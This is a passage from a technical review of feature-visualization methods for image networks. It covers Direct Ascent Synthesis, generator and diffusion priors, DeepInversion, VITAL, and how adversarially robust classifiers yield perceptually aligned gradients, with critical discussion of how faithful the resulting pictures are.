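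### Adding up images of every size

Fort and Whitaker returned to a description that can represent any image. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, stores an image as a set of components P_r with r × r pixels, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224. The program enlarges every component to full size, adds them up and squeezes the result into the valid range:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).

The search changes all the components at once. The 224 × 224 component alone could produce any picture, including the noise that an ordinary search finds, so the method doesn't rule out any picture.

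The smaller components nevertheless change the direction of each step. Take the earlier 16 × 16 image of ones and the filter whose gradient is −1 for one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 for the others. Suppose the program stores the image as a full-size component plus a single value that it adds to every pixel. The slope for the single value is the sum of all 256 pixel slopes, which is 128. A step of size 0.001 therefore raises every pixel by 0.128 through that value, while the full-size component changes each pixel by only 0.001. Broad patterns grow much faster than fine ones because their slopes add up in the smaller components, where those of fine patterns cancel out.

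The search maximizes the same match between image and caption as their plain pixel search on CLIP. At each step, the program averages over 32 copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and with random noise added. It also averages the gradients of three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two trained by others on different data. A search takes only 100 steps, which probably also helps, because slowly growing patterns have little time to build up.

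Part of the pictures' polish also comes from phrases used alongside the main caption. In many examples, Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because the caption's content otherwise tends to appear as written text in the picture. They sometimes gave a positive weight to computer graphics terms such as "volumetric lighting", and a negative weight to "multiple exposure" to stop images from overlapping.

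Fort and Whitaker present their ablation as pictures, without scores. Adding the altered copies and the three models to the plain pixel search gave the image some structure, but it still lacked coherence. Adding the components of different sizes then produced a natural-looking picture. They report that neither the components nor the alterations are enough alone, and that the three models help only marginally and one is sufficient. These judgments are plausible, but the published pictures do not show how often each version succeeds.

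### What the synthesis is supposed to reveal

Fort and Whitaker report that the power of their images falls with the square of the frequency, as in photographs, and take this as evidence that the method leads to perceptually valid images. This evidence is weak, because MACO's starting images have the average Fourier magnitudes of photographs but depict nothing. Part of the slope may also come from the representation itself, because filling components of every size with random numbers already gives an image with more power at low frequencies.

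They claim more broadly that discriminative models, which learn to classify images or match them to captions, retain much of the information needed to produce images, and that a suitable search can extract it. They conclude that these models may differ from generative models, which learn to produce images, more in how people use them than in what they have learned.

Their best support comes from content that a preference for broad patterns cannot supply. Four runs on a caption about a volcanic eruption in Iceland all produced a plume in a landscape, though the details varied. Another test used the embedding of an existing image as the target instead of a caption. The results recovered the main elements, the layout and much of the style, although CLIP was not trained to reconstruct images. The coordinates contain no information about volcanoes, so this content must come from CLIP and the captions.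 These results don't settle how much such images reveal about what a classifier has learned, since a search can only find images that the network accepts and the coordinates help determine which of those it finds.

Fort and Whitaker's claim that every discriminative model has the capacity to generate images goes well beyond these tests. Their image-generation experiments used CLIP models, which were trained on captions that describe images in much more detail than 1,000 class labels do. They say that models other than vision transformers work similarly well, but they give no measurements of quality, and the results vary between runs and captions. They also have no full theory of why the components prevent noise-like solutions. Even some CLIP models were particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason.

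## Priors learned from photographs

A model trained on photographs contains information about what a bird or a school bus looks like, which Fourier coefficients and components of several sizes do not. Since 2016, researchers have built such models, or statistics recorded on real photographs, into the search, and the resulting pictures often show whole objects in plausible settings. As in the dumbbell example, however, such a prior can add content that the unit ignores.

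### Searching the input code of a generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, its input code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over this code instead of the pixels. Their method, DGN-AM, connects two trained networks in series. The generator G draws the image G(y) from a code y, and the network under study processes that image. The search looks for the code with the largest value of

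a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where λ is 0.005. Back-propagation runs from the unit to the image and on through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in CaffeNet, the version of AlexNet in the Caffe package. The reconstruction had to match the photograph's pixels and produce similar activations in CaffeNet. It also had to pass as real to another network, the discriminator, which learned at the same time to tell reconstructions from photographs.

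The best pictures came from codes in fc6, the first layer of CaffeNet in which every neuron receives input from the whole image. An fc6 code has 4,096 numbers, about 38 times fewer than an image, so the generator cannot draw most images. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each number in such a code describes only a small region, so the search adjusts every region without information about the whole, such as whether the picture contains one robin or four. These codes also contain more numbers, which may make them harder to search.

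A generator can still make odd images from codes that no photograph would produce. The team therefore recorded how strongly each fc6 neuron responds to ImageNet's validation photographs, and kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of that neuron's activation. These limits improved the pictures substantially, but they apply to each number separately, so they cannot exclude an unlikely combination of ordinary values.

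The team selected the penalty weight, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. To check whether the method had memorized training images, they looked for the closest photograph of the same class, both in pixels and in the activations of eight CaffeNet layers, and found no evidence of copying.

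### Plug-and-play networks and their update rule

DGN-AM often produced nearly the same image from different random starts. For the unit that represents cardoons, which are thistle-like plants, it produced close-ups against a green background. These resembled the nine training photographs that activate the unit most, but photographs of cardoons in general vary much more.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to increase the variety by turning the search into a random walk. Each step changes the image by

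x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log P(c|x) + noise,

where p is the density of natural images, P(c|x) is the probability the classifier gives to class c, and the noise has standard deviation ε₃. The first term moves the image towards a generic photograph, the second towards the class, and the noise keeps the walk from settling on one image. In this scheme, the unconstrained search that produces fooling images has (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0). L2 decay changes the first value to a positive λ and uses a Gaussian for p. DGN-AM has the same settings, applied to codes instead of pixels.

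The first term needs the slope of log p, which the team estimated with a denoising autoencoder, a network R that learns to remove random noise from its input. If the noise has a small variance σ², then

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

The two-number images with variances 100 and 1 show why. With σ² = 0.1, the denoiser's best guess at the original image multiplies the first coordinate by 100/100.1 and the second by 1/1.1, turning (10, 10) into (9.99, 9.09). The coarse coordinate barely changes because 10 is an ordinary value for it, while the fine one shrinks more because 10 is extreme for it. Dividing the changes by σ² gives about −0.1 and −9.1, close to the exact slopes of −0.1 and −10.

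The pixel denoiser modelled photographs poorly and the walk moved slowly, so the team ran the walk on fc6 codes instead. With a separate denoiser for codes, the pictures still resembled those of DGN-AM. The team suspected that this denoiser had learned the distribution of codes poorly, and got better results by making the generator part of the denoiser. The generator draws an image from the code, CaffeNet turns the image back into a code, and the difference between the two codes gives the first term of the update. A code that does not correspond to a realistic image tends to change in this round trip. The best version, trained without added noise, produced sharper and more varied pictures, and its pictures of cardoons came closer to the variety of the class.

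For small steps, the update rule samples exactly from the density of photographs given the class only if ε₁ and ε₂ both equal ε₃²/2. With the separate denoiser, the team found that unequal values worked better and set ε₁ to 10⁻⁵, ε₂ to 1 and ε₃ to 10⁻⁵. Under the same small-step formula, these values raise the class probability to the power 2 × 10¹⁰, so that version was in effect still a search for a high-scoring code, with slight random disturbance.

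"Plug and play" means that the user can replace the condition network without retraining the generator. Replacing the classifier with an image-captioning network allowed the same procedure to generate images from sentences.

### Matching the activations that photographs produce

A network under study can also supply a prior of its own, because training leaves a record of photographs in it. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel and store a running mean and variance of its activations over the training images. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used these values in a method called DeepInversion. It optimizes the pixels of a batch of images, with the network and its stored values fixed, and adds the penalty

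Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖,

where m_l and v_l are the stored means and variances for layer l, and μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the same quantities for the current batch. The objective also includes the classification error for the chosen labels and the familiar penalties on total variation and pixel values. The method needs no photographs and no second model.

Yin and colleagues wanted such images to train a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher, when the original training data are unavailable. The images can therefore be judged by how well the student learns, without relying on human taste. The table shows how accurately students classified real CIFAR-10 photographs, small pictures in ten classes, after learning only from optimized images. Each row adds one term to the objective.

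| Objective for the images | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| Adding pixel penalties | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| Adding stored statistics | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| Adding student–teacher disagreement | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| Accuracy of the teacher | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

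Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so students trained on images from the search without a prior learned almost nothing about photographs. The stored statistics account for most of the improvement. The last term favours images on which the student's and teacher's outputs still differ, which makes the set more varied. These figures are good evidence that the images as a set contain much of the information the teacher uses to separate the classes, but they do not show that every part of a given image affects the teacher's output.

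Very different activation patterns can have the same mean and variance. Suppose a channel has ten positions. If five have activation 0 and five have 2, the mean and variance are both 1. They are also both 1 if nine positions have activation 2/3 and one has 4. The penalty is the same in both cases, although the channel responds to half of the image in the first and mainly to a single spot in the second.

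Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the whole list of activations instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of it. For a hidden neuron, they are the patches of photographs that excite it most.
2. Run them through the network, sort the activations in each channel from smallest to largest, and average the sorted lists.
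3. Run the current image through the network and compare its smallest activation in each channel with the smallest in the averaged list, its second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.
4. Back-propagate the mean squared difference to the pixels, change them a little, and return to step 3.

If a channel's current activations are 3, 0, 5 and 1 and the averaged list is 0, 1, 2 and 4, the targets are 2, 0, 4 and 1, and this sort-matching loss is 0.5. The loss distinguishes the two channels in the previous example but ignores where in the image an activation occurs. Görgün and colleagues accordingly found layout errors, for instance in the picture of a Persian cat.

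*VITAL* visualizes a class by matching activations in the layers before the output to those produced by photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. The loss does not include the class's score, so swapping the final-layer weights of two classes would leave both pictures unchanged. The class affects the result only through the choice of photographs. The picture therefore shows the features that the earlier layers detect in those photographs, including any background that does not affect the class's score.

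For hidden neurons, the team reduced this problem by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron. They estimated relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a neuron and divides its response among the earlier activations. In one example, a background channel was active on photographs that excite an ear detector but had little relevance to the detector. When the team applied the same weighting to the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture retained only the cap and the colour of the spore print. They left the weighting out of their main class pictures, noting a trade-off between what people find interpretable and what the model uses. If the relevance estimates are right, the other parts of the mushroom in the unweighted picture contributed little to the classification.

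Optimizing images to match photographs activated hidden neurons more strongly than optimizing them to maximize activation. The team tested 90 neurons in ResNet50, comparing the optimized images for each with the 50 photographs that excite it most. The chance that a random optimized image excites the neuron more than a random one of those photographs was 0.56 for *VITAL*, the matching method, 0.31 for the search with Fourier coordinates and 0.26 for MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave. In these runs, the images from the two searches for a maximum usually excited the neurons less than the best photographs did.

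### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models offer a stronger prior than the 2016 generators. One way to use them is to search for a text prompt whose pictures excite the unit, as in *Diffexplainer* (2024). Zhou and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, using a prompt made of a fixed opening ("photo of") and five adjustable vectors. They passed the gradient from the unit back through the picture and the diffusion model to the prompt, and updated only the five vectors.

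EnergyDPS, the sampler of Zhou and colleagues, has no prompt and changes the picture itself while the diffusion model is removing noise from it:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one.
3. Run the estimate through the network under study and read off the unit's activation.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which also adds a little fresh noise.
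5. Add a small multiple of the activation's gradient with respect to the noisy picture.
6. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The weights of the diffusion model and the network under study stay fixed. The aim is to sample from the tilted distribution, which gives natural images more weight the more they excite the unit. If the activation exceeds a set limit, the program skips step 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in 2026 on DINOv3, a model that learned from images without labels. The units they studied were features of a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has an activation at 16 × 16 positions, and the score is 30% of the largest activation plus 70% of the positive activation averaged over all positions. A pattern that excites the feature with strength 10 at a single position scores about 3, while one that does so everywhere scores 10. The activations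 in the comparison therefore partly reflect how much of the picture the pattern fills.

The team tuned each method to activate a feature about as strongly as the feature's top four photographs do, so that no method could produce more realistic images by activating the feature less. The table gives averages for 100 random features. QualiCLIP and NRQM automatically estimate image quality. Four people, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model also saw four pictures per feature, without being told which method made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a concept.

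| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| *Diffexplainer* | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The column for people averages all four raters. In their main results, Zhou and colleagues average only the first three, which gives 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for *Diffexplainer* and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. With the fourth included, MACO moves ahead of *Diffexplainer*, and EnergyDPS stays first. All four raters preferred EnergyDPS, but by very different margins. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02.

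EnergyDPS barely beats *Diffexplainer* on NRQM. In a deeper layer of DINOv3, its lead over MACO disappears on QualiCLIP (0.428 against 0.427) but remains large on NRQM. EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per picture, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for *Diffexplainer*.

Exciting a feature more strongly moves the pictures further from what the diffusion model draws without guidance. For one feature, the kernel Inception distance, which compares two sets of images using a separate network's activations, was 0.32 between two unguided sets. Between guided and unguided sets, it rose to 29.7 when the guided pictures had an average activation of 6.17, and to 64.66 at 16.17.

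### Clear pictures are not necessarily faithful ones

With a learned prior, a viewer cannot tell from the picture alone which parts come from the network and which from the prior. Görgün and colleagues give this as a main drawback of generative priors. Nguyen and colleagues argue in their DGN-AM paper that if the picture for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator could add the grass if it learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass.

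Clarity ratings can't establish whether an image is faithful to a unit, because faithfulness depends on the unit's response, and the raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues had no information about that. A method that ignored the unit and drew four clear tennis balls every time would deserve the top score on their scale.

The *VITAL* study had 58 participants and three tasks:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well a class picture fitted a given word.
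- They rated how well the picture for a hidden neuron matched photographs that excite it.
- They described a picture in their own words, and a text model compared the description with the true class.

*VITAL* did best on all three tasks. In the third, which was the most demanding because participants had no label to guide them, its median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. The second task comes closest to testing faithfulness, but it favours *VITAL*, which builds its pictures from the activations of the photographs that excite the neuron most. None of the tasks asked people to use the pictures to predict a unit's response.

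The network's own output is no better as a check. Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs from other classes into the reference images for ResNet50 class pictures. In the table, a lower FID is again better, and the last column gives the share of pictures that a separate CLIP model assigned to the intended class.

| Photographs from other classes | Recognized by ResNet50 | FID | Recognized by CLIP |
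|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 72.73 | 61.03% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 86.73 | 56.20% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 113.30 | 47.30% |

Training the prior on the wrong photographs made the generated images steadily worse, but the target network, ResNet50, still classified almost all of them as intended. Its labels alone would not have revealed the decline.

Pictures that activate a feature equally can have different content. Zhou and colleagues added a second objective to EnergyDPS, which was to match a caption about a great white shark under water. Across four pictures, the caption score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the subject changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When they instead pulled the picture towards a chosen photograph, it increasingly became a copy of that photograph at about the same activation. These tests are relevant to the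 prior because they show that a preference from outside the feature can determine most of what a viewer sees without lowering the feature's activation.

### The same prior with another network

If the same prior produces different pictures for two networks, the difference must come from the networks. Nguyen and colleagues used this reasoning to test DGN-AM. They trained three networks of CaffeNet's design on 2,000 classes each, the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus altered versions of them. To make the altered classes, they cut photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first network, swapped colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator, trained on normal photographs, for all three networks.

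The pictures for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when a unit responds to them. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the structure, colour and sharpness in their pictures do not come only from the prior.

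The test is weaker support for their further claim that an ordinary classifier's output units capture the global structure of objects. Each of the three networks was trained to distinguish normal photographs from altered ones, so its units had to become sensitive to the alteration. A standard ImageNet network isn't trained to distinguish intact birds from rearranged ones. If its "bird" unit responded equally to both, the generator could still produce an intact bird because of its own training. A more informative control would use a network trained to give the same answer for intact and rearranged objects. If the pictures still showed intact birds, the arrangement of the parts would come from the prior.

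Other DGN-AM results suggest that the generator does not simply impose whole objects. Its pictures for ordinary dog classes often show blobs of fur instead of an animal on four legs. The team suspected that the training photographs were responsible, because few photographs in some classes show the whole object in a standard view. Only 2% did for school buses and 4% for Irish terriers, compared with 31% for table lamps, which came out well. The team moved the standard views from five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network. The pictures for the new classes showed a whole bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier on its feet, while those for the remaining photographs stayed fragmentary.

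The generator learned from ImageNet, which consists mainly of pictures of objects, but it also worked on networks trained on other data. It produced recognizable scenes for a network that classifies 205 kinds of places. The pictures were less sharp for a network trained on videos of 101 kinds of human activity, but that network also has a different design from CaffeNet, so the data may not be the cause.

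A network's design seems to affect the quality of the pictures. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the pictures were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet, although the latter two are more accurate. The generator's codes are CaffeNet activations, so the prior may suit features that CaffeNet represents. The team also considered that gradients might pass less well through deeper networks. An unclear picture from this generator does not show that a network has learned less.

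The optimized videos for the activity network had abrupt transitions between frames, which suggested that the network does not use frame order. The team then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's classifications barely changed, so this finding does not depend on the prior.

### The same network with another prior

Content that remains in the picture when the prior changes is more likely to come from the unit. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and visualized the same 100 features. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479 and the NRQM score from 6.78 to 6.74. They concluded that a narrow prior can distort the pictures and that readers should interpret the explanations relative to the prior.

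This is the right control for separating the two sources, but the scores measure only image quality, not whether a feature that produced wings under the ImageNet model still produced something like wings under the face model. To test that, raters could describe both sets of pictures without knowing their origin, and the experimenter could compare the descriptions feature by feature. Even a faithful method would probably lose some quality here, because a model trained only on faces has to draw other shapes badly or leave them out.

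Comparisons between methods are a rougher version of the same control. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which uses hand-written priors, on hidden neurons of the same network. The two methods often agreed on what a neuron detects, which is better evidence than either picture alone. They differed for some neurons that respond to the faces of people and animals, which DGN-AM did not visualize well. A poor picture of a face from DGN-AM may therefore reflect a limit of its generator rather than what the neuron detects.

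In DINOv3, the *Diffexplainer* pictures often had a different subject from the feature's top photographs, while the MACO and EnergyDPS pictures resembled them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the *Diffexplainer* mismatch to the limits of prompts. The top photographs and the diffusion model behind EnergyDPS both come from ImageNet, so the EnergyDPS pictures could resemble the photographs because of shared incidental content. The MACO pictures' agreement with the photographs is more independent, because MACO's prior contains only the average strength of each wave.

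Varied samples from one prior can also help identify what a feature responds to. For a feature linked to tennis, EnergyDPS pictures with low activation showed green surfaces and court lines, often with little or no sign of a ball. At high activation, every picture contained a ball, while the surroundings varied more. This suggests that a strong response depends on the ball and not on any one background. The reasoning fails for anything that almost always appears with the ball in the training photographs, because the prior would add it to every sample even if the feature didn't respond to it.

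### Networks with little or no training

A network with random weights has learned nothing about objects, but activation maximization with a learned prior would still produce something like a photograph for each of its units. If people rated those images as clear as the images for a trained network, the clarity would have to come from the prior.

The closest test in the DGN-AM work of whether the generator makes good pictures regardless of what the network has learned used a CaffeNet during training. Nguyen and colleagues made pictures from the network every 10,000 training steps. The pictures were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose, for about 200,000 steps, so their quality depended on what the network had learned. The pictures for "swimming trunks" first showed people against a blue ocean and showed the garment itself only at around 300,000 steps. This change must come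 from the network because the generator stayed the same.

The team also trained two networks on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet until they classified every training photograph correctly. These networks reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the normal network. The pictures generated for them were worse than the normal network's but still recognizable. The generator can therefore produce recognizable pictures even for a network that misclassifies about four in five new photographs.

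Zhou and colleagues also applied EnergyDPS to 100 random neurons of DINOv3, which they expected to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate the pictures on the same scale. The neurons averaged 2.24, against 2.90 for the transcoder features, and 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, against 74% of the features. The choice of unit therefore clearly affects the rating when the prior is fixed. But the prior also affects it, because GPT-5.4 gave MACO's pictures of the features an average of only 2.09. With its learned prior, EnergyDPS made supposedly incoherent neurons look slightly clearer than MACO made features that Zhou and colleagues consider interpretable.

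## Networks that give recognizable images without an image prior

The methods so far constrain the search and leave the network unchanged. Another approach is to train the network to keep its answer under the most damaging small changes to its input. Plain gradient ascent on such a network produces recognizable objects without penalties, blurring, random transformations or a generator.

### Training against the worst small change

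Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most harmful small change to each image:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training image with label y, L is the loss and δ is the change to the pixels. The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ε is its limit. For each batch, the program holds the weights fixed and takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, shortening δ whenever its length exceeds ε. It then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. The search over pixels is closely related to activation maximization, and it makes the network train on the nearby images most likely to mislead it.

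For ImageNet, researchers often set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, shifts each value by 0.0077, about two of the 256 brightness levels.

A classifier for images made of two numbers shows how such training changes the gradient. As before, the coarse number has variance 100 and the fine one variance 1. Suppose that two equally common classes have means (5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5). Both numbers are equally informative, because each class mean is half a standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier has weights proportional to (0.1, 1), so its gradient points almost entirely along the fine number. An opponent who can move every image a distance of 1 can cancel the fine difference but not the coarse one. The most accurate classifier against this opponent has weights proportional to (1.84, 1).

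| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy after the worst change of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0.1, 1) | 76.0% | 49.9% |
| Robust | (1.84, 1) | 70.1% | 66.0% |

Even without a prior, gradient ascent on the robust classifier mostly changes the coarse number. The robust classifier is also less accurate on unaltered images, because it uses the fine number less, and that number carries information.

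### Plain gradient ascent on a robust network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks with ε = 3 on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They studied the entries of the last layer before the class scores, maximizing one at a time for 200 steps, starting from noise, a grey image or a photograph. The search could move up to 1,000 from its start, which is effectively no limit because two images can be at most 388 apart.

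On the robust network, the search produced recognizable patterns, and a given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. The patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. On a standard ResNet-50, the same search raised the activation easily, but the images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. A standard VGG16 tends to give clearer images than other standard networks, but its images were still much less recognizable than the robust network's, even with jitter and random rotations added to the search.

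Engstrom and colleagues compared the pictures by eye, without raters or scores. But they chose many of the units at random, so the contrast is less likely to come from picking good examples.

They also changed one photograph to make its last-layer activations match those of another. On a standard network, the activations came close to the target while the image hardly changed. On the robust network, the activations came close only after the image had moved much farther from the original than the ε used in training, and the result resembled the target photograph. So for the robust network, two images with nearly the same activations usually look alike to people, whereas fooling images depend on similar activations for images that look different.

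The same six researchers used robust classifiers to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training photographs, drew a blurry starting image from it, and took 60 gradient steps towards the class while staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image. They scored 50,000 generated ImageNet pictures with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set.

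| Images | Inception Score, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.22 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |

The robust classifier beats BigGAN on ImageNet by Inception Score but has a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suspect that their pictures do well on the Inception Score because they are in effect adversarial examples, which often also mislead other networks into confident answers. The FID is probably the better measure of realism here. The Inception Score also depends on resolution, and the two methods produced pictures of slightly different sizes.

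This search also has an image prior. The starting image already has the typical colours and rough layout of its class, and the limit of 40 keeps the result close to that image, since two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The searches from noise or grey by Engstrom and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a robust network can produce recognizable content without an image prior in the search.

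### Explanations of perceptually aligned gradients

Researchers call the gradients of such networks perceptually aligned, meaning that changing an image along the gradient adds features that people associate with the target. Something specific to adversarial training might cause this alignment, for example that the network has trained on images altered along its own gradients. Santurkar, Engstrom and their coauthors had raised another possibility, that the alignment comes with robustness in general. If so, a classifier made robust in another way should also have perceptually aligned gradients.

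Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average output over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + noise)], with noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value.

The averaging guarantees some robustness. If the two highest averaged probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and σ is 0.5, no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the answer. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, without adversarial training. At each of 300 steps, they maximized the average logit of a class over 20 noisy copies of the image, which could move up to a distance of 40 from the start. The resulting images resembled the target class, while those from a standard network did not. Images made with σ = 1 tended to show a single object, while those made with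 σ = 0.25 had parts scattered across them. Many images still lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

This supports the prediction, but the noisy copies affect the search as well as the network, much like the random transformations that others use as an image prior. The standard network in the comparison had neither noisy training nor noisy copies, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. Adversarially trained networks produce recognizable pictures without averaging over noisy copies, so noise in the search cannot explain every case. Kaur and colleagues did not propose a mechanism of their own.

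Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed one. They assume that photographs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. From any photograph, some small changes stay on the surface and lead to another plausible photograph, while most leave it. A network is off-manifold robust if the changes that leave the surface have relatively little effect on its output f. The measure is

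ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it that leaves the surface. They prove that, for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. In the example of two classes, one can roughly treat the fine number as the direction off the surface. The share is then 99% for the standard classifier and 23% for the robust one.

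The theorem explains little by itself, because the slope in a direction is just how strongly a small change in that direction affects the output. The explanation also depends on the claims that robust training makes networks insensitive to changes off the surface and that people recognize something in a gradient when it lies along the surface.

Their argument for the first claim starts from the training loss. All training photographs lie on the surface, so a network can lose its sensitivity to changes off the surface without making more errors on those photographs. But it needs sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog. Robust training penalizes both kinds alike, but only sensitivity along the surface has a benefit that offsets the penalty. As robust training gets stronger, sensitivity off the surface should therefore fall first, and sensitivity along it only later, together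 with accuracy.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the surface around each photograph, with 128 dimensions out of 3,072. The results matched the prediction for all three kinds. Without robust training, the networks reacted more to random changes off the surface than along it. Stronger training steadily reduced the reaction off the surface, while the reaction along it stayed nearly constant at first. Beyond some strength, the reaction along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

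To test the second claim, they compared each network's gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the slope of log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more like a photograph. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training and then declined. Adversarially trained networks on a 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet showed the same pattern. Robustness alone is therefore not enough to align the two, contrary to the simplest reading of the conjecture that Kaur and colleagues tested. A network that is insensitive to too much, including differences between real photographs, loses the alignment.

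The theory also predicts which parts of an image the gradient should highlight. If the background is independent of the label, the best possible classifier ignores it, so its gradient there is zero. Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter A next to each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. With many classes, the background usually gives information about the class, so the theory does not predict that only the object will appear. For example, grass in a picture of a lawn mower would be consistent with the theory.

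Two gaps remain. The similarity measure uses AlexNet activations in place of human judgment. The theory and tests also concern gradients at photographs, whereas activation maximization may start from noise and take hundreds of steps through images far from the surface. The results of Engstrom and colleagues show that a robust network's gradient is still useful there, but the theorem does not explain why.

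Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly for aligned gradients and found that this made them substantially more robust to adversarial attacks. Robustness and aligned gradients thus seem to promote each other, which fits the idea that both come from low sensitivity to unnatural changes.

### A prior in the training instead of the search

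Engstrom and colleagues also object that a prior in the search adds its own biases to the picture. They present their own pictures as based entirely on the network. This is true of the search, since each step follows only the unit's response. Apart from remnants of the starting image, the picture contains only what raises the activation. If arms appeared next to a dumbbell, the unit would have to respond to arms or to something in them.

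The prior is now applied during training, however, and Engstrom and colleagues call robustness a prior in their title. Adversarial training assumes that an image keeps its label under every change smaller than ε, and they justify the choice of changes by the fact that such changes do not affect people. This assumption about images and human vision is not in the data set. Standard training uses the same photographs, so they cannot explain why the resulting networks differ. The photographs are still part of the prior, because the assumption applies only around them and so determines the directions in which the network may remain sensitive.

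In the earlier notation, a search with a prior maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where s comes from the network and R from the experimenter. Using a robust network removes R but also changes s. The resulting image can accurately reflect the robust network but provide little information about a standard network trained on the same data, so someone who wants to understand an existing network cannot simply substitute a robust one.

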